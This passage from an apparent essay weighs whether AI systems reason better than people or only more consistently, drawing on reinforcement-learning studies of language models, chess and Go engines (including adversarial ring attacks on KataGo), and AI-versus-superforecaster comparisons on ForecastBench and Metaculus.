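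Two other papers support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts at each. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports results on physics problems in which a familiar formula stops applying. Training taught the model all ten skills on which it had originally been right in more than 10% of attempts, but only 6 of the 32 on which it had been right in less than 0.5%. Neither more training nor a different reward helped with this second group.

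Reinforcement learning can therefore act much like a vote, favoring the answer a model already gives most often. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), it helps when that answer is right and can do harm when the right answer is less common. If a rare correct answer never appears in the attempts that the program checks, the model gets no reward for it and may stop producing it.

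The main reply is that these experiments trained models for too short a time, or on problems that were too easy. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cite ProRL, a 2025 project in which longer training enabled models to solve a wider range of problems in unfamiliar kinds of reasoning task. To see why results differ, they trained versions of a small model on easy mathematics problems, hard ones or a full mixture. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each version solved at least once in 128 attempts.

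| Training | Olympiad problems | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Full mixture | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy problems | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard problems | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems did best of the three on every test, but it beat the original model on only two tests, by about one point or less. When Nguyen and colleagues continued this training for four times as long, the overall percentage of problems solved fell, but the percentage rose steadily among problems that the original model had never solved. The model was learning to solve hard problems while forgetting how to solve easier ones.

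Some of those gains may be luck, because a second run of the original model would probably also have solved a few of the "unsolvable" problems. But luck is a poor explanation for a steady rise during training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes the same mix of gains and losses with 256 attempts. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight sampled attempts produced a net gain.

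Reinforcement learning can also extend a skill that the model has barely begun to learn. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a test with algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. A model that had seen worked examples of two linked problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five. Without those examples, it made no progress, even though it could solve the individual parts. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems made by combining existing ones raised pass@k for models of several sizes.

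The largest model in the dispute is Composer 2, a coding system with about a trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rising throughout reinforcement learning, whereas Yue and colleagues found a trade-off between the two. However, Cursor sells the system and supplied the evidence itself.

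Studies of models' internal activity have not settled the question. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed what a model wrote but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity that were absent early in training but present by the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour. Both findings could be correct, since a model might gain new patterns while its representation of arithmetic errors stayed the same. Neither shows whether a model can solve problems after training that it couldn't solve before.

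Evidence as of late 2026 suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable on familiar problems, but can add some ability when training concentrates on hard or unfamiliar ones. Most of the experiments used small open models. Such experiments require a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely release for their strongest systems, so it is unclear how far the results apply to those systems.

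Reliability and ability are also harder to separate on long problems. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts, so 256 attempts in a row will probably all fail. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed 60% of the time. The model has learned no new step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. People who can take and check each step would not need this improvement, so the gain is still compatible with the claim that models are only steadier than people.

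Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit they describe is what the model could solve before reinforcement learning, not what humans can solve. A solution that the model wrote once in a thousand attempts before this training may be one that no person has written. Reinforcement learning could then make the model produce that solution often, though it didn't create it.

### Learning without human examples

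When a chess model is trained only to imitate people, any move they didn't play counts as a wrong prediction, even if it is better than theirs. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, and the rules determine who wins. Training makes the winner's moves more likely, whether or not any person would have played them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, without human games.

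Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because the opponent improves along with the program. The program continues to win some games and lose others, and it can learn from the difference. A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't adjust, so once a model always solves the easy ones and never solves the hard ones, it has little left to learn from.

Proof-checking software provides a similar test in mathematics. Someone writes a statement in a formal language such as Lean, the model proposes a proof, and a program checks that every step follows. An answer key requires someone to have already found the answer, but a proof checker can also be used to reward a model for proving something nobody has proved. It accepts any valid proof, however strange or long. It doesn't test whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so a model may prove the wrong thing.

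Even when training doesn't limit a model to human-level reasoning, the model may not exceed it. Yue and colleagues contrast their results with programs for Go and Atari video games, which did discover new strategies through reinforcement learning. They suggest that language models explore too little of the huge range of possible text, and may need longer exchanges with an environment that responds to them. Language models also depend more on human examples to get started. A Go program can begin with random play because its games still end with a winner. Random text almost never proves a theorem, so a language model needs human writing to get close enough to a proof for the checker to reward it.

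Many kinds of reasoning have no such check. Later events can show whether a forecast was right, and Gao and colleagues used stock returns in this way to retrain Qwen3-32B. But no program can settle whether a legal argument is sound. If people grade the model's arguments instead, it can learn to repeat the graders' mistakes.

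## What explains the superiority of chess and Go programs?

Machines' lead over people is largest and easiest to measure in chess and Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human Go player has reached a rating above 3,900, while the next version, AlphaGo Zero, reached 5,185. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about 6 in 10,000 games against AlphaGo Zero.

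Chess and Go programs might beat people because they blunder less, search through more moves in the same time, evaluate positions better, or use ideas that people lacked. Fewer blunders would support the claim that AI systems are only more consistent. People could offset faster search by taking more time. Better evaluation and new ideas would count as better reasoning, though people may be able to learn the ideas.

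### How the programs choose a move

Chess and Go are both too large to search to the end, so a program looks some moves ahead and then estimates who is winning. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo used two neural networks for this. The policy network suggests likely moves, and the value network predicts the winner from a given position.

A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combines them. The program starts at the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The networks evaluate that position, and the program uses the result to update its average for every move on the way there. Each such trip is a *visit*. At every step, the program follows the move with the highest value of

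Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for moves with a high P, and it shrinks as the program visits a move more often. After hundreds or thousands of visits, the program plays the move it has visited most.

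Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, searches differently. It abandons a line of play once it finds a reply that makes that line worse than one it has already examined. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) notes that Stockfish long relied on evaluation rules written by people and has recently added a neural network. In both kinds of program, search corrects some of the evaluation's mistakes, so a better evaluation reduces the need for search.

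### Fewer blunders

Engines blunder less than people. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examined professional games in which each player often had several hours. In balanced positions, the players' error rate rose steadily through the late middlegame, while the error rate of engines in computer tournaments seemed to stay low throughout. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing number of unresolved fights. Players also get tired over a long game, and the data don't separate the two causes.

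Top chess players can come close to an engine's standard in quiet games. Analysts measure the gap in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn, by comparing the engine's evaluation of the best move with its evaluation of the move played. Lichess put the average loss in the drawn third game of the 2021 world championship at about 2 centipawns a move for Magnus Carlsen and 3 for Ian Nepomniachtchi. Players at this level lose to engines mainly in positions that are harder to judge, which agrees with the earlier finding that a position's difficulty predicts blunders much better than a player's rating does.

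Before professional Go players could study with a strong program, they chose worse moves because they didn't know better ones. *Computers and chess masters* reviews research showing that the quality of Go moves was roughly flat until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning became available. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with younger players improving most. Korean army players, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Studying with a program should not have helped much if carelessness had been the main problem.

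Contests between programs offer a cleaner test, because neither side gets tired or upset. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. A person who matched Master's steadiness and judgement would still have lost badly to Zero, so steadiness can't explain that part of Zero's lead over people.

### Playing without search

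Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a program can play chess without looking ahead. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. They trained a network to predict these 15 billion estimates. During a game, the network rates each legal move once and plays the one with the highest rating. Almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the network could not rely on memory.

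In blitz games, where each player has only a few minutes, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that the network's occasional tactical mistakes hurt it more against programs. The network also had help from Stockfish, which could choose among the network's top moves when the game was already won.

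The result shows that a program can play blitz at grandmaster level without fast search, but not that it can beat the best humans at slow chess without search. The network also benefited from searches that Stockfish had already done, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

Search adds a lot of strength. In a tournament between programs, the value network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, had a rating of 2418 when it chose moves without further search. With a search of 400 simulations per move, Leela reached 2858. A player with a lead of that size can expect to score about 93% of the available points. AlphaZero rose from 1992 to 2470 in the same comparison. Older programs searched far more positions. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion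 in three minutes.

Go programs need even less search. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) estimates that KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, becomes superhuman at 64 visits a move. A professional with a day to think could examine 64 positions but would not judge them as well, so most of KataGo's lead comes from evaluation. The quality of that evaluation depends on the network. A different network that Tseng and colleagues trained needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of top humans.

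Neural networks can now make some judgements that people once made better than engines. One is recognising a *fortress*, in which the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can never break. Search handles fortresses badly because the stronger side still has more pieces at the end of every line. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a network found the only move that reached a fortress and correctly evaluated the position as a draw.

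Better evaluation still comes partly from endurance. The AlphaZero network that Ruoss and colleagues tested had learned from 44 million games. Someone who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 219,000, or about 0.5% as many. The program may have learned better judgement simply by practising for longer, but a person would not gain the same judgement by resting.

### Days per move

Correspondence chess players have days for each move, but their international federation lets them consult engines. In modern games each side is therefore a person working with a machine, so the results don't show whether people alone would catch up if they had more time. In 2005 the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel, using ordinary engines, beat Hydra, one of the strongest chess computers of its day. At that time people could still add something to an engine's analysis. Nearly all top-level games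 now end in draws, so it is hard to tell whether people still can.

Unaided grandmasters with days per move might do much better against Stockfish than they do in a normal game, but no large modern match seems to have tested this. Extra time helps up to a point. In 2003 the psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst reported that grandmasters made more and bigger errors in rapid games than in classical ones, which last several hours. But engines win classical games easily too. Speed could explain their lead only if people kept improving with much more time than classical games allow.

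### Move 37

In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised the commentators. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's, where players were conventionally taught not to play. It estimated the chance that a human would choose this move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The move was strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

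The estimate was possible because AlphaGo had first learned to predict human moves from expert games. In the formula above, an unlikely move has a very small P, so the search explores it little unless its results are good. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move's estimated value must have been high enough to overcome its small P. AlphaGo found the move by departing from what it had learned by imitation.

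A move with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played can still be within human ability. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given a chance of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo responded badly, and Lee won. An unlikely move may be one that players could find but rarely look for.

Professionals soon took up ideas from the programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They counted a move as novel if the sequence of play up to and including it had not appeared before. After AlphaGo, professionals made better moves and departed from known sequences more often, and their novel moves were more often good. This is evidence that programs led people to better ideas, but players may have copied some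 of the novel moves directly from an engine rather than thinking of them.

Cerioli and colleagues also found a change in style. They measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on each other, and found that professionals now leave more of these connected fights unresolved, as engines do. The increase began around 2008, before AlphaGo, though it peaked between 2016 and 2019. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites evidence from 300 years of games that players' moves had been growing more like those of a program like AlphaGo Zero long before it existed, and that the agreement rose steeply after 2017. Programs may have sped up discoveries that people were already making.

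### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers treated an idea, or "concept", as a list of weights, *v*, and took the weighted sum *v·z* as a measure of how strongly the idea is present. Their method had five steps:

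1. They collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training.
2. From AlphaZero's search in each position, they took the line of play it preferred and some worse alternatives.
3. They found weights for which *v·z* was at least as high at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the alternatives. For ideas about avoiding something, they reversed the condition. Among the weights that worked, they chose those with the smallest total size, so that only a few numbers mattered.
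4. They kept ideas that an earlier version of AlphaZero did not know but could learn from examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. They tried to rebuild each remaining *v* from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving ideas. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas, without ever being told what those ideas were.

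| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost.

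The players' scores rose for eight of the 13 ideas, fell for two and stayed the same for three. The study had no comparison group that practised on other difficult puzzles, so the players may have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

If a grandmaster can learn an idea from four examples, it is probably not beyond human reasoning. But people had studied chess for centuries without finding it, so if we included the lesson in a best-effort human baseline, we would be crediting people with AlphaZero's discovery. The method also selected ideas that could be taught to another program, so it can't show how much of AlphaZero's skill could not be taught.

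Ideas that people can learn from the programs probably explain only a small part of the programs' lead. Professionals have studied with superhuman Go programs for nearly a decade, and the programs still beat them. A player who knows an idea also has to work out whether it works in the position on the board, and programs remain better at the judgement and calculation this takes.

### Correct moves that nobody can explain

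Endgame tablebases contain moves that people can see are correct but can't draw a general lesson from. To build a tablebase, a computer starts from every possible checkmate and works backward. It marks each position from which a player can force one of those checkmates, then each position from which a player can force a marked position, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. Tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion positions. In one of these positions, the shortest forced win takes 549 moves.

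The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé studied an earlier record, a win of more than 200 moves with only six pieces on the board. He called the moves "beyond comprehension" and thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner. The moves seem aimless for long stretches before the win appears.

People can learn some of what tablebases contain. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook within 50 moves, which textbooks described as routine. He played against a tablebase, met defenses he had never seen, and failed. After a few weeks of study he tried again and won on the 50th move.

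Nobody has found principles that would let a person play the longest wins, but a child could check any single step of the computer's reasoning. These wins are beyond people only because the reasoning has so many steps, like the earlier proof of ten million trivial lines.

### How amateurs beat the strongest programs

The strongest Go programs also have a weakness that people can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 visits a move. Even with 10 million visits a move, which can take more than an hour, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games.

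The attacking program is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture, often until one move before.

One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy from game records. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

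KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the repaired program. They also tried two repairs of their own: nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a KataGo-like program built on a different type of neural network. The table shows how often new ring attacks beat each version.

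| Repair | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped KataGo defend itself. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recovering. An attack exploiting this weakness won 91% of games when KataGo had 512 visits.

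These losses come from a bias, in the terms used here, rather than from lapses. KataGo misjudges the same kind of position over and over, so a more consistent KataGo would lose in the same way. The likely cause is self-play, since such rings rarely form when the program plays itself and it gets little chance to learn what happens to them. A human beginner can see the danger by counting the empty points next to the ring, a rule that works for a group of any shape. KataGo seems to have learned a different rule that gives the right answer in ordinary games.

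KataGo judges most positions better than any professional but a few worse than a beginner. The contest was unfair in one respect, because KataGo could not learn between games, while its opponent had thousands of games to look for a weakness. A person who could never adapt might have weaknesses just as bad. But people who hear about the ring trick can avoid it, whereas KataGo still lost to new versions of it after training on many examples.

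## What explains the recent success of AI forecasters?

Forecasting differs from chess, where a strong enough player could work out the right answer to any position. Nobody can be certain who will win an election a year away, because some of what will decide it hasn't happened yet. If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit that chance sets on accuracy, an AI system could match them but not beat them by much, however consistently or well it reasoned.

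Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at geopolitical forecasting, particularly if those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that trained people are already near the limit set by *irreducible error*, which nobody can avoid because the events themselves are partly random. The prediction is part of a wider argument about what people can do with tools, in an essay on AI as "normal technology" that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025.

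Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is unclear how much slack to allow for well-known but minor human limitations, such as limited patience in persuasion and poor calibration in forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If an AI system won only because it was better calibrated, that might not refute the prediction. Until someone specifies how much slack to allow, the prediction is hard to refute with a narrow win.

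### Bias, information and noise

Researchers often grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that splits forecasting error into three parts. In one example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks forecasters for the chance of two heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%, which gives an average Brier score of 0.19.

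- **Information.** A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Her forecasts vary from round to round, but the variation follows the truth, and her score improves to 0.125. Nobody who has to answer before the second toss can do better, so 0.125 is the irreducible error.
- **Bias.** A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%. He is too high on average and scores 0.20.
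- **Noise.** A forecaster who hears the result of an unrelated toss, and mistakes it for the first one, also says 0% or 50%. Her average is right, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome. She scores 0.25, which is worse than knowing nothing.

If many forecasters each heard a different unrelated toss, averaging their answers would bring the forecast back to 25% and the score back to 0.19, but no amount of averaging would reveal how the first toss landed.

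For real events, the model imagines that all the relevant evidence, including evidence that doesn't exist yet, adds up to a single number, Z\*. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster has her own impression, Z, of what the evidence adds up to. Both numbers follow bell curves, and Z\* has a variance of 1. The three parameters are then:

- bias, μ, the average of Z minus the average of Z\*;
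- information, γ, the covariance of Z and Z\*, which runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything, even the future;
- noise, δ, the variance of Z that remains after subtracting γ.

The forecaster reports a probability of Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve to the left of x. This formula assumes that she doesn't know about her bias and noise, since she would correct for them if she did.

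### What makes people better forecasters

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people in the Good Judgment Project answered hundreds of questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The project tried three ways of improving their forecasts. It gave some people a tutorial on probability, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events happen. It put some into teams whose members could debate each other's forecasts. At the end of each year, it named the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and let them work together the following year. The project assigned people to training and teams at random, but selected superforecasters based on their performance.

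The table breaks down the improvements in forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. The first three columns of figures give each improvement as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 89% |
| Training, for teams | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 82% |
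| Teams against individuals, untrained | 3.7 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 59% |
| Teams against individuals, trained | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 45% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.9 | 51% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.0 | 8.1 | 23.5 | 50% |

The project designed the training to correct biases, but it worked almost entirely by reducing noise, the erratic variation in forecasts. Lower noise also accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage over other people. Satopää and colleagues conclude that "discipline may matter more than creativity". So a claim much like the one made about AI, that better forecasters are only more consistent, is roughly half true of people.

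Even half may be an overestimate, because the model assigns everyone in a group the same bias. If one member always leans high and another always leans low, the model counts their disagreement as noise, even though rest would not change either of them. It also counts overconfidence as noise, though a person can be overconfident in the same way every day.

By these estimates, individual superforecasters still had some room to improve. Their information level was 0.60, compared with 0.32 for untrained individuals. Reaching 1 would require knowing the future, so 0.60 may or may not be close to the best anyone could do. But their noise was 0.28, compared with 1.02 for untrained individuals, and noise can be reduced. A team that averaged its forecasts would have had less room to improve.

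### Parity on ForecastBench

Several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. ForecastBench, which the institute runs, regularly sets new forecasting questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions", which come from sites where people bet on or forecast events and more often require judgement about a one-off event.

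The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, filters the results and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. These tests did not detect a difference, but that does not prove there is none. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

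The human score comes from the median of many superforecasters' forecasts. Taking the median removes much of the noise in individual forecasts, so matching its accuracy is better evidence of competence than beating a single forecaster. Cassi's system also pools forecasts.

To refute Narayanan and Kapoor, AI systems would have to forecast clearly better than people on geopolitical questions, which make up only part of the benchmark. Matching people isn't enough, because the two would also perform equally well if both had reached the limit that chance places on accuracy.

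### Old forecasts and borrowed prices

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the result a week later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and have not taken part since. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty, which the institute admits becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally make and update forecasts in discussion with colleagues. In the Good Judgment Project, teamwork improved Brier scores by 14% to 18%, so the comparison did not test superforecasters at their best.

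Another objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. That price is a forecast, since a contract that costs 36 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies a chance of about 36%. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

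*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of more than 423,000 forecasts, estimates how well a pure copier would do. On ForecastBench's index, perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. The table shows scores on market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
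| Anyone who copied the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

About three quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored no better than a forecaster that copied the market price, so the objection holds for most of them. Cassi's system and the superforecasters had both seen the market price, and both improved on it. Dominus compared their forecasts with the market price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's, and Cassi's system scored 0.022 better. The difference of 0.005 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, and the superforecasters' result comes from only 57 questions.

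Prices still complicate the comparison, because traders have already done much of the reasoning behind a price and a forecaster who starts from one may add only a small correction. The baseline models' scores without prices suggest that a language model alone, without search or other tools, would do badly on these questions. We don't know how well Cassi's system would do without prices.

Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they put its chance at 100%, compared with the low 90s for the market and less than 90% for the AI system. But the Federal Reserve usually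 decides on rates eight times a year, so the test covers few decisions, and a correct forecast of 100% is weak evidence of skill. Satopää and colleagues found that superforecasters sometimes made their forecasts too extreme as a deadline approached, perhaps because they wanted to come first.

### Contests against live forecasters

When Good Judgment replied, it could still point out that people had won every seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus by a large margin. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI might overtake its best forecasters, called Pros, by the middle of 2027. In the next results, the margin had nearly disappeared.

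*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, September 2026) reports on a contest held from January to April. Ten Pros answered 99 questions that 173 AI systems, or bots, also received, so the human baseline was current. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. It then compared the Pros' combined forecasts with those of ten bots chosen by their results on other questions.

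*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, covers the following season. In the table, a score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
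| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The Pros have never lost, but their lead in the latest contest could have been due to chance. This is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench provides, and neither shows an AI lead. The spring questions all resolved by May, so the contest can't show how the two sides compare on events several years away.

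Pooling their forecasts helped the bots a great deal. In spring, nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot, even though the two teams were nearly level. According to Metaculus, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while the team of ten bots scored −1.3. Different bots may have found different evidence, but part of the improvement probably came from random errors cancelling out. If so, individual bots lacked the consistency that supposedly explains their success. By summer, only four of the ten Pros outscored every bot. Adding weaker bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.1.

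The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots won, they often won by a larger margin. Human lapses could explain the Pros' occasional large misses, but the bots may also have found something the Pros had missed on those questions. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest in which people and AI systems compete individually. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI systems took the top two places for the first time in early September 2026. The forecaster Robert de Neufville works with Preseen, a company whose system came third in the previous Cup. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he nevertheless compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove AI is as good as people.

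The Cup also rewards answering many questions. In each of the three Cups from summer 2025 to spring 2026, every person who finished ahead of Metaculus's own leading bot had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Even an excellent forecaster who skips half the questions has little chance of placing high, and an AI system never has to skip one for lack of time. Part of the AI systems' success in the Cup may therefore come from answering more questions. This explanation would apply less to the seasonal contests, where the Pros answered nearly every question.

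### What the newer systems do better

Tirelessness can't explain why the bots improved, because they were just as tireless in the spring of 2025, when they lost to the Pros by 20 points. Something else must have changed in the following year, though tirelessness may have become more useful once the bots could reason well enough to benefit from it.

De Neufville attributes the recent success of AI forecasters to their speed and breadth. He thinks AI systems still have worse judgement than people because they lack the feel people get from experience for how things tend to go. But he now considers judgement less important than he once did. People often use it as a shortcut when a proper analysis would take too long, and an AI system doesn't need the shortcut. He writes that a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system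 read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

If de Neufville is right, the machines do well because they can reason for longer in the time available, which is part of the steadiness claim. A person with a translator and a week for each question could do the same research, and better human judgement might then put people ahead again. None of the contests described here tested this, and de Neufville's connection with Preseen gives him an interest in its success.

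Several results fit his account:

- AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions in May, about two months before they did so on its market questions. Dataset questions depend more on looking up records and calculating how often things happen.
- In the spring contest, the bot team beat the Pros on questions that asked for a number and lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. There were only 21 numerical questions, however.
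- The winning bot ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus's own bots, which used a simple prompt and a news service, missed the top ten for the first time.

People may also retain an advantage on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Scott Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, which goes a little further than the Metaculus results. But experts he spoke to in late 2026 believed that AI was still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions. They were preparing an experiment to measure the difference.

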